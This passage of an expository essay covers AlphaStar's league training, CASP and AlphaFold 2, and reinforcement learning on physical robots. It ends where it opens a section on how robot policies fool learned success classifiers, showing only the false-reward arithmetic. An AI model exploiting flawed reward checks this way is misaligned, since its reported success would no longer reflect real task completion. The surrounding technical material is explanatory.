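| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then learning from results | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human habits | 1,400 |
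| The same, with rewards for human building plans | 1,540 |

In StarCraft II, the program trained without human games scored below the built-in computer opponent's easiest setting, which scored 418. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero did better without human games. Imitating human games, one of what Karpathy calls "weaker means", gave the StarCraft II program the start that made its practice productive.

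AlphaStar also needed a different way to choose its opponents, because self-play in StarCraft II can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an early attack beats investing in the economy, investing beats a heavy early defence, and that defence beats the early attack. A program whose latest opponent attacks early learns to defend. Its next version learns to invest, and the one after that learns to attack early again, so each version beats the one before it but the program makes no overall progress.

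The remedy was a league of past and present versions. A program choosing an opponent from the league does so with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is its own chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly it favours the hardest ones. With p at 1, opponents that it beats 100%, 80%, 50% and 30% of the time come up in 0%, 14%, 36% and 50% of games. The program therefore spends no time on opponents it always beats.

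The league had twelve programs in training, in three groups:

- Three main agents, one for each race, which became the final players.
- Three main exploiters, which trained only to beat the current main agents. DeepMind reset them periodically to the imitation stage, so they could find a new weakness.
- Six league exploiters, which looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

By the end the league held almost 900 saved players. They formed about three million circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of these circles involved an exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. In the tests on one map, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the mixture of self-play and past opponents. But it won an average of 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for methods that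 also used past opponents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

The exploiters resemble the attackers that researchers later trained against KataGo, but DeepMind included the exploiters in training from the start. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* notes that using the three kinds of agent greatly increases the computation. Each of the twelve programs ran on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days.

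The simulator also helped by supplying hidden information during training. The part of AlphaStar's network that estimated the chance of winning could see the opponent's side, although the program played using only what a player would see. In one experiment, the program won 82% of test games when trained with this information and 22% without it. The poker programs used the other player's cards in the same way. A robot learning in a real kitchen has no simulator to supply what its cameras miss.

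### What the programs had mastered

Both projects simplified the game or the player's job, in different ways.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 17 of 117 heroes, and no items that let a player control several units | All three races, on four of the seven maps then in use |
| What it sees | About 16,000 values from the game software, all at once | Lists of units and a simplified map, with full detail only inside a movable camera view |
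| Hand-written parts | Buying items, the order of learning abilities, the courier that delivers items | None |
| Speed | Reacts in 217 milliseconds on average | At most 22 actions in five seconds, and delays of several tenths of a second |
| Human knowledge in training | Hand-chosen rewards | 971,000 recorded games |
| Final test | 2–0 against the world champions, then 7,257 public games | 30 rated games for each race |

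Both programs received data from the game, so neither had to interpret the screen. Berner and colleagues explain that drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computing they needed many times over.

The final limits on AlphaStar followed a dispute about fairness. In December 2018 an earlier version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in all ten games. That version could see every visible part of the map at once and had looser limits on its speed than the final one. It played only one race on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype with a camera view later lost a game to MaNa. For the final version, DeepMind added the camera view and stricter limits, and consulted professionals about them. TLO, who was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, judged that the program's control was excellent but not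 superhuman and that playing against it felt fair.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map and aim more precisely than a person at places outside its view. It also received information that people have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of enemy units. Capping its number of actions doesn't make it comparable to a person either, because a computer can carry out several unrelated actions precisely in quick succession. But its speed was probably not the main reason for its success, because loosening the speed limit made it slightly weaker in tests on one map.

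DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached the top league with all three races. About 90,000 players had a rank on the European server, so fewer than 200 ranked above it. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, while TLO's was about 6,335. By the game's matchmaking formula, AlphaStar would have beaten him in about 46%, 31% and 19% of games. These estimates come from 30 games with each race, against people who did not know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test didn't measure how AlphaStar would fare against people who could play it repeatedly.

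"Mastered" therefore means something different for each game. OpenAI Five beat the best team in the world at a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar played an almost complete version of StarCraft II and became one of the best few hundred players, but it probably wasn't the best.

### OpenAI's own condition

Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams that a computer can simulate in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances. This condition is narrower than Karpathy's three, because it requires an opponent as well as a fast, resettable environment with a score. A zero-sum game provides an exact result and, through self-play, an opponent of the right strength. The other requirements are a simulator and enough computing to run it at that scale. OpenAI used between 80,000 and 172,800 processors to run its Dota 2 games, and DeepMind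 ran 16,000 StarCraft II matches at a time for each of its twelve programs, or 192,000 in all.

The condition doesn't include frequent rewards, which OpenAI used throughout. StarCraft II meets every part of the condition, yet the program that learned without human games scored below the easiest built-in opponent. That experiment was much smaller than OpenAI's, and the program had no rewards for gold or buildings, so the result doesn't refute the claim. But it suggests that a simulator that takes little compute and an exact result may not be enough in practice without either intermediate rewards or examples of good play. "Solve" is also too strong, since KataGo trained under similar conditions and still loses to attackers that play like beginners.

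A smaller project shows how much the computing available for trials matters. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes programs trained for days on limited equipment and a single map, with the same rules and way of checking results as AlphaStar. Learning from results improved them in all three experiments, but they could compete with only some of the built-in opponents.

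### Language models in the same games

Since 2024, researchers have mostly used StarCraft II to test language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes AlphaStar's computing requirements as prohibitive. It also describes the switch to a text version of the game, in which the model chooses a strategy and other software moves the individual units. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), a language model uses a second, trained model to predict the result of a planned action before taking it. This raised its win rate by 30%, 15% and 30% against three levels of the built-in opponent.

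In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split the work between two models. JEV, a fast model, picks one action at a time from a list. On its own, it failed to beat even a weak built-in opponent within 20 minutes and never built a second base. The list contained only what it could afford at that moment, so saving for a base would have meant repeatedly turning down things it could buy. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set longer-term goals and reserved money for them, the pair won all four games against opponents that don't cheat, two of them at the strongest such level. They lost at the next level, where the opponent can see more of the map. They also won only 7 of 105 small battles, in which success depends on moving each unit well. Ma and colleagues improved other parts of the system at the same time, so GPT-6 Astra may not account for all of the gains.

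A different approach is to have a language model write a program that plays the game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave models a description of the game, an interface to it and an empty file. The model wrote, tested and revised a program, which then played 16 unfamiliar scenarios without further help. At the highest difficulty, where the built-in opponent cheats, programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won no games, while those from three sessions with GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12. Against the strongest opponent that does not cheat, Astra's programs averaged about 14 wins out of 16 within an hour of development.

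These models had much the same result to learn from as AlphaStar but learned more from each game. In one session, a program won just before time ran out. The model replayed the game with extra logging and found that the program kept no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so its army was wandering around the map. The model added a search routine, and the next win took 67% less game time. AlphaStar's learning method would have recorded the slow game only as a win. Practice still helped these models. In a simpler dungeon game, their success rate was 10 to 78 percentage points higher when they could run the game than when they wrote the program without trying it.

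These opponents were all built-in programs, which are a weak test of skill. AlphaStar's network trained only by imitation beat the strongest built-in program that doesn't cheat in 96% of games in one match-up, yet ranked above only 84% of human players. The programs that cheat are harder, but beating them doesn't show how a system would do against professionals.

Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. It also reports that T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted. The model would watch the game through a camera and react and click no faster than an average person. These terms would remove two of the advantages that OpenAI Five had over OG, the direct feed of game data and the view of everything at once.

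## Protein structure prediction and its blind contest

Protein structure prediction lacked two of the main advantages that game programs had. A game of StarCraft II has an exact result as soon as it ends, but checking a predicted protein structure requires measuring the real one in a laboratory, which can take years. Nobody had a simulator that folded proteins quickly and accurately enough for a program to practise on, either. Even so, in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind test.

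### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. A gene sets the order of the residues, and the chain then folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The order is easy to read from the DNA, but the shape is hard to measure.

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal from many copies of the protein, send X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. The detector records the strength of each ray but not its phase (where the wave is in its cycle), so researchers must recover the phases another way. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph many thousands of copies lying at different angles and combine the pictures into a three-dimensional image.

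In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) estimate that determining a single protein structure takes months to years. Laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by then, while biologists knew the sequences of billions. Decades of experiments had covered 17% of the residues in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

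In principle, a computer could simulate the forces between the atoms until the chain folds. Jumper and colleagues explain that this has proved very difficult even for proteins of moderate size, because the simulation takes too much computing, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and models of the physics are not accurate enough. Faster computers would help only with the first problem. A program that practised in an inaccurate simulator would learn to predict the simulator's shapes instead of the real ones.

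### Sealed predictions

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did not work as well in real use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, say that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structures they claimed to predict. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded with a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since:

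1. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and keep the structures secret.
2. The organisers publish the sequences, and predictors typically have three weeks to send in their models.
3. Independent assessors, who know the teams only by number, compare the models with the measured structures.
4. The organisers publish the results and hold a conference.

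Moult chose protein structure prediction partly because it has a relatively clear-cut endpoint, as The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* reports. So, like games, it became a standard test partly because people could check the answers.

The contest, CASP, had too few targets to train a program by trial and error. CASP counts 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, or about 80 every two years, while AlphaFold 2 trained on about 10 million samples.

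### The GDT score

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible, then see how far the central carbon atom of each residue is from its measured position. They measure this in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on.

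Suppose a protein has ten residues, and the model places them 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 12 Å from their measured positions. Four are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the GDT is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90)/4 = 67.5. If the last residue were 30 Å away instead of 12, the GDT would not change, but the more traditional measure, the square root of the average squared distance, would rise from 4.5 to 9.8 Å. GDT therefore gives credit to a model that is mostly right but has one badly placed end.

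As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues describe a model that scores around 20 as largely random. At around 50, the overall arrangement of the chain is correct. Above 80, more and more of the details are also correct, and above 95 the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

Measuring a protein's structure is slow and expensive, but once that is done, a computer can calculate a prediction's GDT almost at once. The score is objective and ranks partly correct answers, so it has most of the properties Wei asks for in a check.

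### Slow years, then two jumps

In the first contest, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. Predictors could rely only on the structure of a related protein, because relatives keep much the same shape even after their sequences have become very different. Better tools for finding distant relatives raised the scores until 2002. Progress then largely stalled until 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

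Progress came from an old idea about evolution. If two residues touch, a mutation in one may damage the protein unless the other changes too, so across hundreds of related proteins the two positions tend to change together. Researchers had looked for such pairs since the first contests but found many false ones, because if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. From around 2010, new statistical methods that analyzed all the pairs at once could separate most direct links from indirect ones. By 2017, neural networks could turn these patterns into estimates of distances between residues.

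In 2018 these methods raised the best scores on the hardest targets from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind entered for the first time that year with the first AlphaFold, which predicted distances between residues, then adjusted the chain to fit them as closely as possible. It won by an unusually large margin, but had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that the year's advance was about twice the recent average.

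The 2020 improvement was much larger. AlphaFold 2, a completely new program, had a median GDT of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the best models from other groups scored below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a median main-chain error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

The models were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and his colleagues could test which was true with a protein from a single-celled microbe, because its structure was unknown and so couldn't have been leaked. They had held X-ray data for the protein for almost a decade, but couldn't determine its structure because they couldn't recover the phases. A sufficiently accurate model can supply approximate phases, and AlphaFold 2's model, which later scored around 80, readily solved the structure. The other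 groups' models, which scored about 55, were too rough to be good starting points.

CASP has kept its answers secret since 1994 and scored predictions with GDT since 1998, so ease of checking cannot explain why scores stayed flat from 2002 to 2016 and then jumped. As with Go, the jump needed better networks, but it also needed many more known protein sequences.

### How AlphaFold 2 builds a structure

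AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. A second table describes how each pair of residues relates in space. The program can also use the structures of a few relatives, if any are known.

Both tables then pass through 48 processing blocks, which rely on attention. To update an entry, the network calculates how relevant each of the other entries is and takes an average weighted by relevance. If three entries hold the values 10, 4 and 2 and receive weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 8. The real entries are long lists of numbers, and training determines how the network calculates the weights.

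In each block, columns that change together in the first table alter the matching pair in the second, and the second table influences which parts of the first receive attention. The block also compares pairs in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If residue 10 is 5 Å from residue 40, and residue 40 is 6 Å from residue 80, then residues 10 and 80 can't be more than 11 Å apart.

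The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the residues as separate rigid pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and rotates each one step by step. The chain may break along the way, so the program can correct one part without rearranging the rest. A final physics-based calculation removes impossible bonds but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

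The program then feeds its result back through the whole network, a step Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the structure developed, they extracted the intermediate structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes. For one bacterial protein, the program found the final shape within the first few blocks. For a small protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the shape several times and needed almost the full depth of the network.

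AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each residue. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 residues takes about a minute on a graphics processor, not counting the search for related sequences.

### Answers paid for in advance

AlphaFold 2 was trained by supervised learning, not trial and error. Supervised learning adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the difference between its answers and stored correct ones. The correct answers came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit solved structures. The archive covered about 100,000 proteins in 2021, but DeepMind trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018, so the training set was somewhat smaller.

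In each training step, the program predicted the structure of a stretch of 256 residues and compared it with the measured structure from the viewpoint of each residue in turn. The main training took about a week, and fine-tuning took four more days. Training used 10 million samples, so the average protein came up about a hundred times. If each sample had needed a new six-month experiment, the experiments would have taken five million years. At six months per protein, the archive represents about 50,000 years of laboratory work.

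A stored structure also contains far more information than a score. If the program had received only a reward of 67.5, it could have learned that its model was partly right but not which parts were. The measured structure gives the correct position of each of roughly 2,000 atoms in a stretch of that length.

DeepMind also supplemented the archive by having a trained network predict about 350,000 unknown protein structures. It kept the network's most confident predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. Accuracy improved considerably, although nobody had checked the new examples in a laboratory. The method works only if the program's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. On 10,795 newer protein chains, the correlation between the two was 0.76.

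Protein structure prediction is a strong exception to Karpathy's low ranking of imitation. Programs that copied human games of Go or backgammon also copied the players' mistakes. The protein archive holds measurements of real proteins, with some experimental error, so a program trained on it isn't limited to human skill. Robot demonstrations are more like the game records, since each one shows how a person happened to do the task.

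The case fits Wei's law only if the archive counts as preparation, like the answer key that makes a mathematics exam easy to mark. Wei allows for that, but it means a task can be easy to verify because governments spent decades paying for the answers. Lupas and colleagues put the public investment at many billions of dollars. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also stresses that AlphaFold rests on decades of laboratory work. According to Sosnick (2023), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, gave three reasons why the problem suited AI, of which only the last concerns verification: it involves a massive search, over 100,000 structures were available for training, and success is easy to measure.

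Tests on known structures can also mislead, because a program may do well by finding a similar protein in the archive, and researchers who repeatedly test on the same structures can fit their methods to them without noticing. CASP avoids this by using structures that no predictor has seen. Jumper and colleagues ran a similar test on 3,144 newer chains without a close relative in the training data. The median error was 1.46 Å, worse than in the contest but still good. The contest figure was for separate sections of proteins, while this test used whole chains, whose parts are harder to place relative to one another.

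### Where the stored answers run out

The contest has expanded to other problems, whose answers come from the same kinds of experiment as those for single proteins. The archive holds fewer of these answers, so the results show how well prediction works with fewer known examples. In 2022, methods built on AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of complexes, in which several chains fit together. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that progress mostly stalled in the 2024 round. By then many groups had access to AlphaFold 3, which also handles small molecules, RNA and DNA. The figure for high-accuracy complexes in the table comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

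| Problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT above 90, almost unchanged since 2022 |
| Complexes of proteins | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Even the most successful group did poorly on three of eight |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, with many large misses |
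| RNA | Almost all models were poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several shapes | Five partial successes among ten targets |

Predicted structures of single proteins are probably as close to the measured ones as the accuracy of the measurements allows. In 2024 the predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures.

RNA is the clearest case of scarce data. The archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason neural networks do no better than older methods for RNA, although they acknowledge that RNA may be inherently harder to predict.

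A more direct test comes from drug development. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that five pharmaceutical companies had trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their private structures. The companies kept the structures on their own computers and shared only the changes to the model's parameters. The share of 1,056 test structures that the model predicted with high accuracy rose from about a third to more than half. The model's design stayed the same, so the extra training structures probably caused the gain. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

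More stored structures may not solve every problem. An antibody and its target do not evolve together as two parts of one protein do, so their sequences contain little evidence of where they touch. Single proteins with few relatives, which often come from viruses or parasites, are hard to predict for a similar reason. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 brought little improvement.

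Predictions of how tightly small molecules bind were also poor in 2024. The best ranking agreed with the measured one at 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, against 50% for guessing. The groups' rankings didn't improve after the organisers gave them the measured structures.

The check is less certain for molecules that move between several shapes. One RNA from HIV has two measured shapes, and the closest prediction lay between them. That prediction may have been wrong, or it may have matched a real shape that no experiment has captured. AlphaFold 2 has a related limit because it was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and a protein may take other shapes too.

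The contest has also corrected exaggerated claims. CASP (2026) notes that some researchers said deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA. In the blind tests, deep learning methods were usually no better than the older ones, and both failed badly when no related structure was available.

### The 2026 round and the contest's funding

For the seventeenth round, in 2026, the organisers concentrated on these weak areas and asked laboratories for targets that AlphaFold 3 struggles with, so average scores will be hard to compare with those of earlier rounds. The organisers also say that the narrower focus makes good targets harder to find.

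The first results appeared on 30 November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their models. The report comes from the winners' side and gives rankings without accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether predictions for immune complexes have become reliable.

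The contest costs little compared with the experiments it relies on, but its funding has become uncertain. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a record of the US government grant for the organising centre at the University of California, Davis, lists $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. The organisers still ran the 2026 round, releasing its first targets eleven months after that date, and in November the contest's website still listed the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor.

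Scientific American (2026) reported in August that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Moult doubts that this will slow the field, because DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in 2024 and other groups have since built their own versions.

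## Robots that learn by trial in the real world

AlphaFold 2 learned from measurements that laboratories had already made, and its training used each one about a hundred times. A robot that learns by trial has no such archive and has to produce its own data. Without a good simulator of the task, it must make every attempt with a physical arm, no faster than its motors can move.

### What one attempt costs

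The price of a physical attempt has six parts:

- Time: software can run a game faster than people play it, but it can't speed up a motor. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained a low-cost arm that chose one action about every two seconds. After ten hours of practice it moved about three objects a minute.
- Resets: somebody or something has to undo each attempt before the next one. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training robots by trial, had a robot learn to put an object back as well as to move it. The two skills took 105 minutes, a little under an hour each.
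- Wear: Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, began with robots of the same specification. Two months of picking up objects wore the fingers of their grippers into different shapes.
- Safety: a robot that is still learning tries random movements, and some would drive its hand into the table. In SERL, the policy sets a target position ten times a second, and the motors pull the hand towards it like a spring. If the stiffness were 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 cm inside the table would press the hand down with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. SERL therefore keeps the target close to the hand. At 1 mm, the same spring presses with 2 newtons.
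- Supervision: Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had a person watch the robot during training, ready to take over. Training lasted between one and two and a half hours for most tasks. Their system, HIL-SERL, is the successor to SERL.
- Detecting success: before training on a new task, the HIL-SERL team typically spent about five minutes steering the robot through successes and failures. This gave them some 1,200 labelled examples, from which a network learned to tell the two apart.

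### Why a folded towel is hard to score

A person can see at a glance whether a robot has folded a towel, but the robot's software receives a grid of colour values from a camera, without any marking of edges, corners or layers of cloth. A programmer could require the towel to cover no more than a quarter of its full area, but a crumpled heap would pass. Requiring a rectangular outline would rule out the heap, but that rule would fail whenever the robot's arm hid a corner and would accept a rectangle with cloth bunched underneath.

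Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that training a model requires either many examples of a task done correctly or enough knowledge of what is correct to score an attempt. For towel folding, people can supply both, but only as fast as they can fold towels or check folded ones.

The robot's own sensors can score some other tasks. When a robot grips a connector firmly and pushes it into a circuit board, the position of its hand shows whether the connector is in. A walking robot can measure its speed and the angle of its body. A gripper that has caught something can't close completely, and Google relied on this signal in its largest experiments in learning by trial.

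### Google's grasping experiments

Levine and colleagues placed between 6 and 14 robot arms in front of metal bins filled with household and office objects. Over two months in the mid-2010s, the arms tried to pick something up more than 800,000 times.

A neural network took the camera picture and a proposed hand movement and estimated the probability that making the movement and then closing the fingers would grasp an object. To choose a movement, the program drew 64 proposals at random, kept the 6 that the network rated highest, and drew 64 more close to those. After three rounds, it began the highest-rated movement. It repeated this process two to five times a second, so the arm could adjust if an object rolled away.

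The robots started with random movements, which picked something up in 10–30% of attempts and produced about half the data. The rest came from attempts using the latest version of the network, which the team updated four times during data collection.

The robots scored their own attempts in two ways. If the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, there was something between them. This check often missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it was holding. If the two pictures differed, it had been holding something.

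In tests on objects it had never seen, the trained system failed in 20 of 100 attempts when the robot put each object back, and in 17.5% of the first 30 attempts when it had to clear a bin. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed in 35% of attempts on the first test and 51% on the second. More practice lowered the failure rate. Networks trained on the first eighth, quarter and half of the data failed in 47.5%, 37% and 25% of the bin-clearing attempts.

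*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) then used seven robots and about 1,000 different objects to collect 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. The method is a form of the Q-learning used to play Atari games. An Atari program compares at most 18 actions, but a robot's hand can move in any direction by any distance, so QT-Opt samples possible actions to find a good one, much as the 2016 system did. The reward was 1 if the robot was holding an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for every step.

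Random movements would have earned this reward too rarely to learn from, because the policy now also had to open and close the gripper, lift the object and decide when to stop. The researchers therefore began with a simple script that lowered the open gripper at a random spot, closed it and lifted it. The script succeeded in 15–30% of attempts, and the learned policy took over once its own success rate reached 50%.

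A policy trained only on the stored attempts picked up unseen objects 87% of the time. After a further 28,000 attempts with the policy as it improved, it succeeded in 96% of 714 test attempts. The 2016 method scored 78% on the same test. QT-Opt also learned to make objects easier to grasp, for example by knocking over a ketchup bottle. The 2016 method could not learn this because it predicted only whether the next grasp would work.

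QT-Opt's scoring was good but imperfect. Of the 28 attempts scored as failures, 3 had succeeded, but the comparison of photographs missed them, probably because the objects were small. Several other times, the robot lifted a toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the attempt, which counted as a failure because the octopus then slipped out.

Kalashnikov and colleagues report a total of about 800 robot-hours. That works out to one attempt every five seconds, which seems fast for an attempt that can include up to 20 steps and a drop, so the figure may leave something out. Seven robots running day and night for four months would log about 20,000 hours, so most of the calendar time was spent on something other than recorded attempts. The data came from several separate experiments.

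Grasping suited this method because each attempt took seconds and dropping the object back into the bin reset the task. In the 2016 experiment, the bins had sloping sides so that objects would not get stuck in the corners. The gripper and a camera could also show whether a grasp had succeeded, and clumsy attempts often did. In the 2018 experiment, people replaced the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and at weekends. Safety limits that kept the arm from hitting the bin did put some small objects in the corners out of reach. Hardly any of these advantages apply to folding a towel, since random movements would almost never fold one and closing the gripper on it does not show how it is folded.

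### The list of obstacles in 2019

A year after QT-Opt, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. It considered data centres and recommendation software as well as robots.

1. The program has to learn from old records of how someone else ran the system.
2. It can make only a limited number of trials.
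3. There are very many possible states and actions, often on a continuous scale.
4. Some safety limits must never, or almost never, be broken.
5. The program can't see everything that matters, such as wear in a motor, and conditions change.
6. Nobody has stated the reward exactly, or it combines several goals.
7. The people in charge want to understand why the system acts as it does.
8. Decisions have to come in real time.
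9. Movements, sensor readings or rewards arrive late.

Only the sixth obstacle is directly about checking, though the ninth is partly about it when the result of an action takes months to appear. A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), defined each obstacle mathematically and released a set of test tasks that included them. Later experiments on real robots made the most visible progress on the second obstacle.

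### From months to hours

In DayDreamer, Wu and colleagues reduced the number of physical attempts by also training robots on a world model's predictions. The system uses an earlier version of the world-model method later used to collect diamonds in Minecraft. While the robot moves, its policy trains on thousands of predicted sequences at a time, each 16 steps long.

Researchers placed a four-legged robot on its back and gave it no simulator or demonstrations. It rolled over within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. A person stepped in only when it reached the end of the practice area. When the researchers began pushing it with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The robot received frequent rewards, based on its sensor readings, for being upright, for the right joint angles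 and for speed. Each later reward counted only once the robot had largely met the earlier goals.

Learning took longer when rewards were rarer. One arm earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin, and earned 10 for dropping it in the other bin. It needed eight hours to reach 2.5 balls a minute, close to the rate of people steering the arm with a joystick. Two standard learning methods only learned to pick up balls and drop them in the same bin. Wu and colleagues suspect that those methods needed more practice than was feasible.

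SERL and HIL-SERL went further with a small amount of human help. A person first steers the robot through the task 20 to 30 times. Training then draws half its examples from these demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts. SERL updates its networks several times for each action the robot takes. A network already trained to recognise ordinary photographs processes the camera images, so the robot doesn't have to learn to see from scratch.

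In HIL-SERL, a person also corrects the robot during training, briefly taking over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck. These corrections become less frequent as the policy improves, and by the end of training the robot needs none.

The table compares policies that learned by trial with policies that only imitated people. Every policy that learned by trial succeeded in 100 of 100 test attempts. In SERL, the imitation policies had 100 demonstrations. In HIL-SERL, they had the same demonstrations and amount of correction as the policies that learned by trial, except in the Jenga task, where they had 50 demonstrations.

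| Task | System | Training time | Success with imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a part into a circuit board | SERL | 20 minutes | About 10% |
| Press a cable into a clip | SERL | 31 minutes | About 20% |
| Insert a memory card | HIL-SERL | 1.5 hours | 29% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | HIL-SERL | 2 hours | 41% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | HIL-SERL | 6 hours | 2% |
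| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | HIL-SERL | 1.25 hours | 8% |

A hundred successes in a row are strong evidence that a policy is reliable, because one with a true success rate below 97% would achieve this less than one time in twenty. Researchers at the University of Washington also set up SERL on their own robot in under three hours, and the robot learned to insert a peg in 19 minutes, again succeeding in all 100 attempts.

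Practice far outperformed imitation in these tasks, which supports Karpathy's low ranking of imitation. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6 for imitation. Because later rewards are discounted, learning from reward favors policies that finish sooner, while imitation doesn't reward a policy for being faster than its demonstrations.

However, each policy did only one narrow task. In the memory card task, the robot usually started with the card already in its gripper. Longer assemblies, such as an IKEA shelf, needed separately trained policies with scripted movements in between.

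### Learned checks, and how policies fool them

For tasks whose success the robot's own sensors can't measure, SERL and HIL-SERL both train a classifier, a network that estimates from camera images the probability p that the task is complete. SERL uses log p as the reward, so an image gets a reward of −0.01 if p is 99%, −0.69 if p is 50%, and −4.6 if p is 1%. HIL-SERL gives a positive reward when the classifier detects success and no reward otherwise.

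HIL-SERL's classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate on test images. That may not be enough early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of successes and 95% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it would reward 9 or 10 of the 10 successes and about 50 of the 990 failures, so about five of every six rewards would be false.

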